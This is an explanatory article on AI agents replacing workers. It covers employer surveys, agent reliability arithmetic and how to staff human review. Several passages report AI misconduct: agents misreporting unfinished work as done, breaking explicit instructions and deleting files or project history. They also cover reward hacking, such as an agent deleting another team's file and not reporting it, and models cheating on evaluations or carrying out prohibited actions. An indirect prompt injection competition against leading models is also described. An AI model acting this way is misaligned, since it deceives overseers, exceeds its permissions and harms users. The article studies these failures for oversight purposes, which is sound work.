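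### Who publishes these numbers

Nearly all of these firms sell something an employer might buy after reading the results. Robert Half earns fees when companies hire, and the page with its 32% figure also promotes staffing firms as a way to handle AI-related hiring problems. Orgvue's product chief said companies deploying AI without understanding the work in detail have "a workforce intelligence problem", and Orgvue sells software for solving it. Careerminds earns money from layoffs through outplacement services and also sells a tool for avoiding unnecessary layoffs.

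This probably influences the questions and the headlines, though it doesn't make the answers false. Careerminds found that 21.4% of respondents thought AI had fully replaced the roles without operational problems, and 66.1% thought it had successfully replaced some of them. A company selling agents could have used the same survey to announce that AI had replaced at least some roles at nearly nine in ten organisations.

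None of the published employer results separates agents from other AI and automation, so they can't show how often agents in production failed at the work of the people who left.

### Counting the savings

Careerminds asked whether rehiring had cancelled out the savings from the cuts. Rehiring cost more than the cuts had saved at 30.9% of organisations, while 42.4% broke even and 26.7% came out ahead. In the heading above these results, Careerminds claims that redundancies cost more than they saved at 75% of organisations, a figure it could only reach by including those that broke even.

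Careerminds also gives the last two figures as 42.37% and 26.69%, neither of which corresponds to a whole number of people out of 600. Unless it weighted the answers, fewer than 600 people must have answered this question, presumably those whose organisations had rehired. If so, the figures leave out the organisations that never needed to rehire, where the cuts are most likely to have saved money.

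Another widely quoted figure, attributed by Axios to Orgvue, is that companies spend $1.27 for every $1 they save from layoffs, including costs such as severance pay and unemployment insurance. Axios doesn't say what period the figure covers. If a company saves the $1 every year but pays the $1.27 only once, it is 27 cents behind after the first year and 73 cents ahead after the second. It would stay behind for longer if it also had to pay for AI software and for people to check its output.

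Rehiring itself costs little. Visier found that returning employees got a 5% raise, against 2% for colleagues who had stayed. It estimates that this extra 3% would cost the finance industry $19 million, assuming that companies laid off 83,000 people and rehired 7.5% of them at an average salary of $100,000. That is about 0.2% of the $8.3 billion a year that all 83,000 would earn at that salary. Visier acknowledges that its estimate leaves out severance and lost productivity. Those costs, and the cost of mistakes made while the job was empty, are much more likely to determine whether a cut saved money.

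### What Gartner's 80% can show

The research and advisory company Gartner surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025, all at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion that were testing or using AI agents or other automation. About 80% reported workforce reductions. Companies with higher returns on the technology had cut staff at almost the same rate as those with modest or negative returns (Gartner, 2026).

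Gartner's 80% is so far above McKinsey's 14% partly because Gartner chose large companies that were already trying the technology. Gartner also seems to have counted reductions made for any reason. Angelo (2026) reports in *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* that the companies cut jobs whether or not the technology was generating returns. Gartner (2026) separately estimated that only 1% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 happened because AI had made employees more productive.

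The finding is good evidence against the idea that layoffs are the main way companies profit from AI. If they were, the companies with high returns should have cut staff more often than the rest. The finding is much weaker evidence that layoffs don't help, because companies don't decide at random whether to lay people off.

Imagine 200 healthy companies and 200 struggling ones. Of the healthy companies, 140 cut staff and 77 of those (55%) get high returns, compared with 30 of the 60 (50%) that make no cuts. Of the struggling companies, 180 cut staff and 63 of those (35%) get high returns, compared with six of the 20 (30%) that don't. Cutting staff raises the chance of high returns by five percentage points in both groups. But struggling companies make more cuts and have lower returns anyway, so the benefit disappears when a researcher combines the groups. About 80% of all companies with high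 returns have cut staff, and so have about 80% of the rest. With different numbers, combining the groups could hide harm from layoffs.

Gartner's published comparison also treats a 1% cut and a 40% cut alike. Helen Poitevin, the Gartner analyst who led the work, told Angelo that many companies seemed to be making small, one-off cuts. A small cut might have no visible effect on returns even if every job removed was unnecessary. The executives also reported their own companies' returns, at most a few years after adopting the technology.

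Poitevin concludes that the companies with the best returns use AI to make their people more productive and invest in skills. That may well be good advice, but the same objection applies, since companies that are doing well can afford more training. She also accepts that layoffs "may create budget room". A company can save money on wages without getting a better return from its AI, and a company that is short of cash may have cut jobs mainly for that saving.

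### The forecasts of reversals

Two research firms' forecasts appear in many articles about rehiring. Forrester's *Predictions 2026*, published in late 2025, forecast that half of the layoffs attributed to AI would be "quietly reversed", with the jobs returning offshore or at lower wages. Gartner (2026) predicted in February that by 2027, half of the companies that attributed headcount cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles.

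Forrester's forecast is by far the bolder one because it is about how many layoffs will be reversed, while Gartner's is about how many companies will rehire. In the example with 300 companies, a modest increase in rehiring would make Gartner's forecast come true, but more than 90% of the jobs would still be gone.

Some later accounts present the predictions as findings. TNW's headline, *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, puts Forrester's forecast in the present tense. Forrester's own *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* changes "half" to "over half". ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring* reports that Forrester supported the forecast by saying that 55% of companies regretted their cuts. Orgvue's survey found the same percentage in early 2025 and is probably Forrester's source, so articles that quote both firms may be counting one result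 twice.

As of December 2026, Gartner's forecast looks plausible. About a third of the relevant employers say they have rehired, and others still have time to do so. There is no good evidence that Forrester's forecast has come true. Half of the 214,218 US job cuts that employers have attributed to AI since 2023 would be about 107,000 jobs, and the named cases are far smaller. Commonwealth Bank withdrew 45 redundancies, and Klarna began its new hiring with two freelancers. Ford's 350 engineers had not lost their jobs to AI. An Associated Press report carried by KSL this autumn said it was "unclear how common such reversals are".

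Forrester's forecast is also hard to prove wrong. If a company cuts a support job in Ohio and later pays a contractor in another country to do the work, the job won't show up in Visier's records or in a count of rehired employees. Lucy Beaumont of SHL told the Associated Press that companies don't always publicise their reversals, perhaps because shareholders liked the original cuts. Moving the job abroad might still save money, even though the company was wrong to think software could do the work. Replacing a $60,000 job with a $25,000 one, for example, saves $35,000 a year.

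In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction in 2026. Now 39% expect one in the coming year.

The share of employers who reverse their cuts could rise, because two-thirds of the US cuts attributed to AI since 2023 came in 2026 and many of those employers have had little time to discover a mistake. But it could also fall. Most of the employers who have already rehired probably made their cuts when agents were considerably less capable, so cuts from late 2026 may last longer.

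## Why do agents that pass tests fail in daily operation?

In Robert Half's survey, many of the managers who restored roles had needed more supervision or quality checks than they expected. Presumably most of them had seen the software do the job well before they cut anyone. An agent can score well on a test and still make many mistakes at work. A test usually measures the share of a fixed set of tasks that an agent gets right. In daily operation, the agent handles thousands of requests while the company changes its policies, the supplier changes the model and some customers try to trick it.

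### Small errors over many steps

If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes an n-step task without an error with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes about 82% of 20-step tasks without an error, and at 99.9% it completes about 98%.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
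| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

It is hard to tell in a test whether an agent gets 99% or 99.9% of steps right. In 200 separate steps, a 99% agent would make about two mistakes and a 99.9% agent probably none, and luck could easily hide the gap. But on 20-step tasks, the 99% agent fails nine times as often. This is a good reason to keep tasks short, as most of the teams that Pan and colleagues surveyed did.

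The steps in a real task are rarely independent. An agent might get every step right on nine out of ten orders but only 90% of steps right on the rest, such as orders paid for partly with a gift card. It still averages 99% per step, but it completes 91% of 20-step tasks instead of the 82% expected if steps were independent. There are fewer failures, but they are concentrated among customers with gift cards, 88% of whom get a wrong result. Pal and Bhattacharya likewise note that multiplying the step probabilities underestimates success when most cases follow the same common paths.

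The formula also applies only if no mistakes are corrected. If an agent checks each step, catches 90% of its errors without rejecting any correct work, and succeeds on 99% of second attempts, its success rate per step rises from 99% to about 99.9%. It then completes about 98% of 20-step tasks.

Retrying helps much less if the second attempt repeats the first mistake. An agent that has misread the returns policy will usually misread it again, and may approve its own wrong answer if it also checks the work. A check works better when it uses different evidence, such as the bank's record of a payment.

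A retry can also do damage. If an agent refunds £140 for a pair of boots and crashes before recording it, its replacement may find no record of the refund and issue it again. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends giving each operation an identifier before the agent carries it out. The payment system can then recognise the second request as a repeat and return the first result instead of sending more money.

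### Once in five tries, or every time

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time may be very useful or nearly useless, depending on how many tries it gets. If its attempts are independent, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times. Researchers call these measures pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of tries. A high pass@k is often enough for a programmer, who can run tests on five versions and keep one that works, but a customer who asks for a refund gets only one try.

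The average success rate also doesn't show whether a company can plan around the failures. Two agents can both average 80%, one by always failing the same fifth of its tasks and the other by failing each task one time in five. The company can give the first agent's weak tasks to people and let it do the rest unsupervised. It can't do that with the second agent, because any task might fail.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the reliability of agents using 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran 165 general assistant tasks and 26 simulated airline customer service requests five times each. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on all five runs. Over that period, reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the general ones, while accuracy rose much more.

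The study's consistency score can fall when an agent improves. A task counts as fully consistent if the agent always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and an agent that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36 out of 1. An agent that goes from never solving a hard task to solving it half the time therefore becomes more useful but less consistent. Consistency is only one part of the overall measure, which also covers robustness and whether an agent's confidence matches its results, but it is one reason to read the slow progress alongside the accuracy figures. The study also predates the models released since the summer.

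A test can be wrong. Earlier research had found errors, including incorrect answer keys, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On those, the agents' most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, though the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones.

### 188 mistakes that nobody notices

If a company receives 10,000 requests a day and reports a resolution rate of 94%, its agent escalates 600 requests to people and counts 9,400 as settled. If 2% of the settled cases are wrong, 188 customers a day get a wrong answer or a wrong amount of money. Staff see the escalated requests in a queue, but they find the 188 errors only if customers complain or somebody checks closed cases.

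The number of unnoticed errors can grow while the resolution rate improves. If the company raises the rate to 97%, the agent settles another 300 requests a day. These are probably harder, so it might get 20% of them wrong. That would add 60 errors a day, for a total of 248, about a third more than before.

An agent that passes every test before launch can still make mistakes in daily operation. If it gets 200 test cases right in a row, its true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. For an agent that settles 9,400 cases a day, that would mean up to 141 mistakes a day. The rate could be even higher if the test cases don't resemble real requests or if something changes after launch.

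An error rate of 2% may still be lower than the staff's. IRS employees gave wrong information in 7% of the calls that auditors checked. But employees tend to make different mistakes from one another, and a colleague may notice them. An agent with a wrong rule applies it to every customer the rule covers.

### Sources, models and systems that change

An agent that searches an old copy of the returns policy will miss a holiday extension, even though the model works exactly as it did in the test. The outdated wiki page at Amazon caused harm in much the same way.

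Agents can also fail when a supplier replaces the underlying model. Teams told Pan and colleagues that their instructions and checks depended on how a particular model behaved, so a newer one could break a working process. One team kept old models running alongside the new ones for this reason. A new model that is better in general may still cause trouble, for instance by adding a polite sentence when the next program expects a bare number.

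The systems an agent connects to change too, but current agents handle some of these changes surprisingly well. When Rabanser and colleagues renamed fields, changed date formats or made tools fail at random, most models did nearly as well as before. Rewording the user's request without changing its meaning caused some models more trouble. A change in what a field means is harder to handle than a change in its format. If a field called "date" used to hold the order date and now holds the dispatch date, the agent will get no error message and will calculate every return deadline from the wrong day.

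Failures like this can last longest where no engineer looks after the agent. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent in the legal department of a large aerospace company. People without engineering training had built it, and it had begun to handle sensitive work. When someone asked how they would find out if it stopped working correctly, and who would get the alert, nobody could answer.

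Levy and Berger list nine kinds of failure to check for:

- the model changes or becomes unavailable
- a tool stops working or returns different fields
- the agent's documents are missing or out of date
- a permission or password expires
- the output no longer has the required form
- a scheduled run doesn't happen
- the answers gradually get worse
- the agent has no owner, perhaps because its builder changed jobs
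- the company has no record of how important the agent is or when to retire it

Several of these failures produce no error message. An agent that loses access to one folder may keep answering from the folders it can still open. The paper proposes catching such failures with scheduled checks that test the agent on a few questions with known answers and confirm that it can still reach its sources.

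There is little evidence for this proposal so far. Levy and Berger tried a prototype checker on six scenarios they had written themselves, and it reached the expected verdict each time. They didn't measure how many agents fail silently or how many failures the checker would miss. The checker is also an AI tool, so someone has to make sure it keeps working.

### Too much access, and people who exploit it

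An agent's permissions determine how much damage a mistake can do. Kiro, for example, could delete a live environment at Amazon because it had an engineer's broad access. Ordinary tests rarely reveal excessive access, because an agent that could have deleted a database but didn't still gets full marks. Jarmak points out that a warning in an agent's instructions doesn't remove any of its permissions, and describes an incident in which the same permissions gave access to both a database and its backups.

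Tests of ordinary tasks also tend to leave out dishonest users, such as the hackers who got Meta's support bot to hand over Instagram accounts. Attackers can also reach an agent without talking to it. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to find such attacks. 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and at least some attempts succeeded against every model (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). The organisers also wanted to know whether attackers could take over an agent without its user noticing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped design the competition,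 so the result isn't just a rival's criticism.

Newer models differ widely in how well they resist hidden instructions. The security startup Gray Swan, which ran the competition, launched a public record of its safety tests in December 2026. Within 15 attacks, hidden instructions worked 2.3% of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Argon but 94.3% of the time on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Models that companies can download and run themselves generally did worse, so a company that chooses one to save money or keep its data private may need stronger protection.

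Even 2.3% is less reassuring than an ordinary error rate of the same size, because attackers, unlike honest customers, look for the request that confuses an agent most. Once a request works, they can use it again.

### Cases too rare for the test

Pal and Bhattacharya studied 251,734 purchases by a multinational company, from order to invoice payment. The average purchase had about six recorded steps, but the longest had 990. The steps were of only 42 kinds, which makes the process look easy to learn.

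The purchasing process looks less simple once you account for the type of item, the amount of money and whether a person or a program was acting. At that level of detail, about 1.7% of decisions on what to do next were of a kind that appeared fewer than 50 times in the records. Each purchase involved roughly five decisions, so up to 9% of purchases contained at least one of these rare ones. A test set of 200 typical purchases would include at most about 18 such purchases, and most of the rare situations wouldn't appear in it at all.

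A rare case isn't necessarily hard. The simulated agent in the study copied whatever staff had done most often in the same situation, but a language model can read the purchasing rules and work out an answer it has never seen. So the 9% measures how often past records offer little evidence about the right next step, and a good agent should get many of those purchases right. But a company that tests only typical purchases won't learn which of them its agent gets right.

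### Reports of work that isn't finished

Companies often count a task as done because the agent reported it done, but these reports can be badly misleading. In one set of coding trials that Jarmak cites, a model submitted work every time but solved the problem in only 44% of cases.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this in practice. It covers 20,574 sessions in which developers used coding agents on 1,639 software projects, mostly between September 2024 and April 2026. A language model searched the conversations for points where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions, and a second pass removed claims that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118 problems. Two people checked 200 of them and found that 93% were genuine.

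In 38% of the problems, the agent had broken an explicit instruction. In 27% it had misread what the developer wanted, and in 23% it had misreported its own work, for example by saying that a feature worked when the developer could see that it didn't. Faulty code appeared in only 18%. The categories overlap. Tests of coding agents mostly check whether the code works. They are much less likely to check whether the agent followed its instructions or reported its progress honestly, though failures of both kinds were more common than faulty code.

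About 90% of these problems only wasted developers' effort and reduced their trust, and 8% did damage that was easy to reverse. In 11 cases the damage was hard to undo, such as when an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. Tang and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the agents were safe, because developers were watching and stopped many mistakes before they spread.

Of the problems with a visible fix, 91% were fixed only after the developer objected. But the study only counted problems that a developer had objected to or corrected, so the figure mostly leaves out mistakes that agents fixed on their own. It also leaves out false reports that developers believed, which matter more for an agent working unsupervised.

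Problems per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Better models probably explain part of the drop. The growing use of command-line agents, which had fewer problems per message than agents inside a code editor, may explain another part. But developers tend to give command-line agents larger jobs, and when those agents did damage, 39% of it reached the wider project or outside systems, compared with 14% for agents in editors.

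False reports made up a growing share of the remaining problems, but the increase isn't statistically clear within either type of agent, so it may also reflect the move to the command line. The share of problems in which an agent broke an explicit instruction rose for both types, which is stronger evidence that agents were improving faster at writing code than at following instructions.

### Passing the check without doing the task

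Reward hacking means passing the check on a task without doing what the check is meant to measure. Models often learn it in training, where they are rewarded for passing. A support agent judged by its resolution rate could do the same by closing difficult cases without solving them, which would raise the rate as long as the customers didn't write back.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with repeated runs of 25 scenarios across 20 models. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that an agent deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The agent would have passed a check that looked only at free space.

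| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates cover only situations that offer a chance to cheat, so the 63% for Gemini 3.8 Flash is not a share of all its work. But Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, argues that agents meet such chances many times a day in normal work. If a company's agents met 1,000 of them a day, the best model would cheat about eight times and the worst about 628 times. The rates for two Google models differ by a factor of almost eight, so a company can't judge this risk by supplier.

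Cheating also makes other test results less trustworthy. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. A model may seem able to complete a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the test. Clearer instructions don't always prevent this. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but carried them out anyway, according to The Decoder.

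To test for this itself, a company has to build shortcuts into its tasks and watch whether the agent takes them. Thaman (2026) tested 13 models this way in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. The shortcuts included skipping a verification step, working out the answer from nearby data and tampering with the code that judged the result. Some tasks were chained together to imitate longer work.

### What teams with agents in production report

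*Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan and colleagues, draws its 86 systems from a survey of 306 people who build agents. Asked for their biggest challenge, 38% chose core technical performance, which covers reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more work, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance.

One reason is that many teams had no good way to measure reliability. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no standard set of test cases with known answers. Those 15 compared versions on live users, collected feedback or asked experts. Programmers can run their code and see whether it works, but a team whose agent handled insurance approvals might learn of a mistake only after losing money or delaying a patient's approval.

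The agents had reached production anyway because their builders restricted them. In 16 of the 20 cases, the agent followed a sequence of tasks that people had set in advance. Some agents could read data but not change it, and the work of others had to pass fixed checks before it took effect. The reliability of these systems therefore depends partly on the restrictions, and a company that copies the agent without them shouldn't expect the same results.

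### How far better models help

Agents have improved greatly since late 2025. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) collected 240 freelance projects, including product designs, animations and data analyses. The projects had taken professionals an average of 28.9 hours, and half had taken 11.5 hours or less. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

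In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, compared with 17.9% for the previous version and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, it scored 51.4%, up from 31.4% for the previous version but below the 53.9% scored by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

A score of 41.3% on projects of this length is impressive, and the index may even understate it, because the professionals' work counts as a success by definition and another freelancer given the same instructions might not have matched it either. But Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required dealing with people, so the index is a poor guide to customer service. It also measures average success, not whether an agent that completed a project once could do it again.

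Company failures from 2024 and 2025 are therefore poor evidence of what current models can do. A model from late 2026 would probably skip far fewer surveys than Salesforce's agent did. Other old failures are still relevant because they had causes outside the model. A company that gives an agent an engineer's full access today takes much the same risk as Amazon did with Kiro, even if the agent is less likely to make a bad decision.

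Better models should get more steps right, handle more rare cases and detect more often that a page looks out of date. But they can't apply a policy that nobody has given them, or flag that an agent's owner has left if the company keeps no record of owners. AISI has also warned, according to The Decoder, that a more capable model may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more harm, even if it cheats no more often.

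Companies are also likely to give better agents longer tasks, which offsets some of the improvement. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 82% of 20-step tasks. If a new model gets 99.9% of steps right and the company gives it 200-step tasks, it will also complete 82% of them.

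## How many people does it take to supervise agents?

The number of reviewers depends mostly on how many of an agent's actions people check. An agent that takes 5,000 actions a day might need 36 full-time reviewers or seven, and the seven can catch most of what the 36 would if they check the right actions. Either way, the reviewers' pay reduces what a company saves by cutting staff. Teams told Pan and colleagues that even the most powerful models cost very little to run compared with the time of doctors or senior engineers, so the reviewers' pay may well exceed the cost of the software.

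### Four ways to check an agent's work

**Approval before each action** gives a person the chance to stop every error before it does harm. It is also the slowest method, because the work has to wait for the reviewer. If only senior people may approve, as in the rule that Amazon denies introducing, the reviewing is left to the staff with the least time to spare.

People who have to approve too many requests stop reading them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes software practitioners who said they had given up reviewing the information in permission requests because of time pressure, fatigue or overload. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weak user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports involving agents and users' files. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

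Even people who read an agent's requests approve many actions they didn't ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. One group had to decide on every action and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. In a second group, a model approved eight actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven unrequested ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, and a person had approved each one that went through. A third group set rules in advance and blocked only 40%, mostly because they chose to be asked each time and then agreed.

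Some of those approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which few users would mind. Excluding that action, the people who had to approve every action blocked about 68%.

**Reviewing random samples** is cheap and gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, provided reviewers recognise the errors they see. It is a poor way to prevent harm, because a 20% sample misses about 80% of the errors, and those it catches have usually already reached the customer.

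**Reviewing only the risky cases** puts the same hours where they are likely to matter more. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends everything else to a person. The gate sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. A shop could let its agent refund £20 without review, require a person to approve a £1,400 refund, and block any change to the shop's own bank details.

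This works only if the sorting is accurate. Yan also tested a language model that classified software tools by what they could do. It failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked, and stopped 4% that it should have allowed. Sorting will also miss errors that look routine, so a company still needs to check a small random sample of the low-risk cases.

**Monitoring with the power to stop** means one person watches many agents and switches them off if something looks wrong. It needs the fewest people and suits sudden, visible failures, such as refunds tripling in an hour. However, the first few hundred bad refunds will have gone out before anyone stops the agents, and a slow decline is much harder to notice.

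In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether 48 physicians and final-year medical students would notice an AI system getting worse. The participants classified 40 heart recordings with help from the system, whose accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. Afterwards, only 12.5% said without prompting that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes. Their accuracy with the system's help fell from 81% to 58%. Requiring half of them to make a judgment before seeing the AI's answer didn't help overall.

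The experiment was short and artificial, and a real system is unlikely to fall to zero. But it is a good reason not to rely on a supervisor's impression that all is well. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers use monitoring tools to find malfunctions that a busy physician would miss. A company could similarly track the error rate in its random samples each week.

### A worked example

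Suppose an agent takes 5,000 actions a day and each review takes three minutes. Reviewing every action would take 250 hours a day, or about 36 people working seven hours each. Reviewing 20% would take 50 hours, or about seven people.

If 100 of the actions are wrong, a random 20% sample will contain about 20 errors, and reviewers who catch 75% of the errors in the sample will find about 15. If the company instead has the same seven people review the 1,000 actions with the highest risk scores, and these contain 80 errors, they will find 60.

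| What people review | Reviewers | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A random 20% | 7 | 15 | 85 |
| The riskiest 20% | 7 | 60 | 40 |
| Everything | 36 | 75 | 25 |

Reviewing everything takes 29 more people than reviewing the riskiest 20% and catches 15 more errors a day, so catching each extra error takes about two days of one person's work. That could be worthwhile for an error in a drug dose, but hardly for one in a £20 refund.

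Suppose 50 people used to do this work, at about four minutes per action, and the company announces that it has saved 50 salaries. It has saved 14 if people review every action, and 43 if they review only the riskiest 20%. The 43 falls to 40 if correcting each of the 60 errors takes another 20 minutes.

The remaining 40 errors a day add up to 10,000 a year over 250 working days. If salaries are $50,000 each, cutting 40 of them saves $2 million a year, and the saving disappears once a missed error costs $200 on average. With random sampling, 85 errors a day get through, and the break-even cost falls to about $100. The 50 employees made mistakes too, so only errors beyond their usual number should count against the agent. But the calculation leaves out the price of the software, and good reviewers may earn more than the people who used to do the work.

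The 75% catch rate is probably too high. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system that rates teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, the seven reviewers would catch 35 of the 80 errors and wrongly question 92 correct actions. The experts caught large errors more often than small ones, so the ones they missed may have mattered less.

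### Finding the cheapest review that works

The 20% in the example is arbitrary. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to calculate the share that people need to review. The method, called READY, comes from the AI data company Scale AI and searches for the cheapest review policy that meets a reliability target.

1. The company runs the agent on cases with known answers. It records whether each answer is right and how confident the agent says it is.
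2. On half of the cases, it tries different confidence thresholds. Answers above the threshold go through, and a person reviews the rest. It picks the threshold that needs the least review while beating the target by a safety margin.
3. It then fixes the threshold and tests it on the other half. The policy passes only if the target is met even at the lower end of the statistical uncertainty.

If the agent keeps a share c of the cases and gets a share a of those right, and reviewers get a share h of the remaining cases right, the reliability of the whole system is

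R = c × a + (1 − c) × h.

Chatrath and colleagues tested this with 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. A typical question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 70.4% of the cases itself and got about 84% of those right. If human reviewers handle the rest and are right 90% of the time, overall accuracy is 0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.90, or about 86%.

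Two systems with almost equal accuracy can need different amounts of review. Without any review, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of the cases right and Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To reach 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. In the example with 5,000 actions a day, GPT-5.4 would need three or four more reviewers. A company that chose its agent by accuracy alone could easily pick the one that costs more to supervise.

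The test on fresh cases also ruled out a policy for GLM-5.2. The policy seemed to reach 76.2% reliability with only 10.9% of cases reviewed, but its true reliability could plausibly have been as low as 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, which left so few thresholds to choose from that people had to review every case.

A target of 76% still leaves up to one case in four wrong. A target above 90% was impossible because the study assumes that reviewers get 90% of their cases right. With a target of 85%, people would have had to review more than 90% of the cases for every system. The study also covers only one kind of task, and only review after the agent has finished.

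No one reviewed the cases, so the 90% reviewer accuracy is an assumption. Chatrath and colleagues calculate how low it could go before each policy failed. Sonnet 5's policy needs reviewers who are right at least 67.7% of the time, and GPT-5.4's needs 80.5%. The experts in EduPanel caught 44% of wrong answers and accepted 90% of right ones. Roughly half of the answers that Sonnet 5 passed to reviewers were wrong, so reviewers with the same rates would be right about two-thirds of the time, which is slightly too low even for Sonnet 5's policy.

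### What a looser rule costs

Pal and Bhattacharya estimate the cost of supervision from a company's past records, before it has an agent at all. The records that determine when their rule escalates a step also show how often each situation comes up, and therefore how often the rule will call for a person. The expected cost of a case is

(number of steps × cost of an automated step) + (number of escalated steps × extra cost of a human decision).

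A second version adds a penalty for each mistake the agent makes on a step that nobody reviews. Loosening the rule lowers the cost of human decisions but raises the penalties.

To test this, they built a simulated agent from the earliest 80% of the purchases in their data and ran it on the other 20%. They varied how unpredictable a step could be before the agent had to pass it to a person.

| Rule | Human decisions per purchase | Purchases with no mistake by the agent |
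|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3.02 | 55.6% |
| Medium | 2.26 | 49.6% |
| Loose | 1.90 | 45.2% |

For every 100 purchases, the loose rule requires 112 fewer human decisions than the strict one but results in about ten more purchases with a mistake. If each decision takes three minutes of a $50-an-hour employee's time, the loose rule saves $280 in labor. It therefore saves money overall only if fixing a faulty purchase costs less than about $27.

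The share of steps an agent handles is a bad guide to how many people a company can do without. In their data, across all the purchases, the medium rule left 72% of steps to the agent, but only about half of purchases were completed without a person. Under the strict rule, the agent handled 53% of steps and completed 7% of purchases without a person.

The simulated agent was much cruder than a language model. The study counts any departure from what staff did next as a mistake, even if it was harmless, and treats every human decision as correct, which is even more generous than the 90% assumed in READY.

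### Why reviewers miss more as agents improve

Both methods treat reviewers' accuracy as fixed, but it probably falls as agents get better. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge first argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that when machines take over routine work, people become supervisors and lose the practice they need to step in when the machine fails.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily supervisors miss a coding agent's errors. In the experiment, 36 people completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the visible checks but contained a hidden fault. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 faults. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases they missed, so a company can't find bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

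People who fixed a hidden fault spent 10.8 minutes on the task on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. If a company pays for three minutes per review, its reviewers may miss such faults.

Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty. If the effect is real, it is a problem for anyone supervising a reliable agent, because hundreds of correct actions may separate failures.

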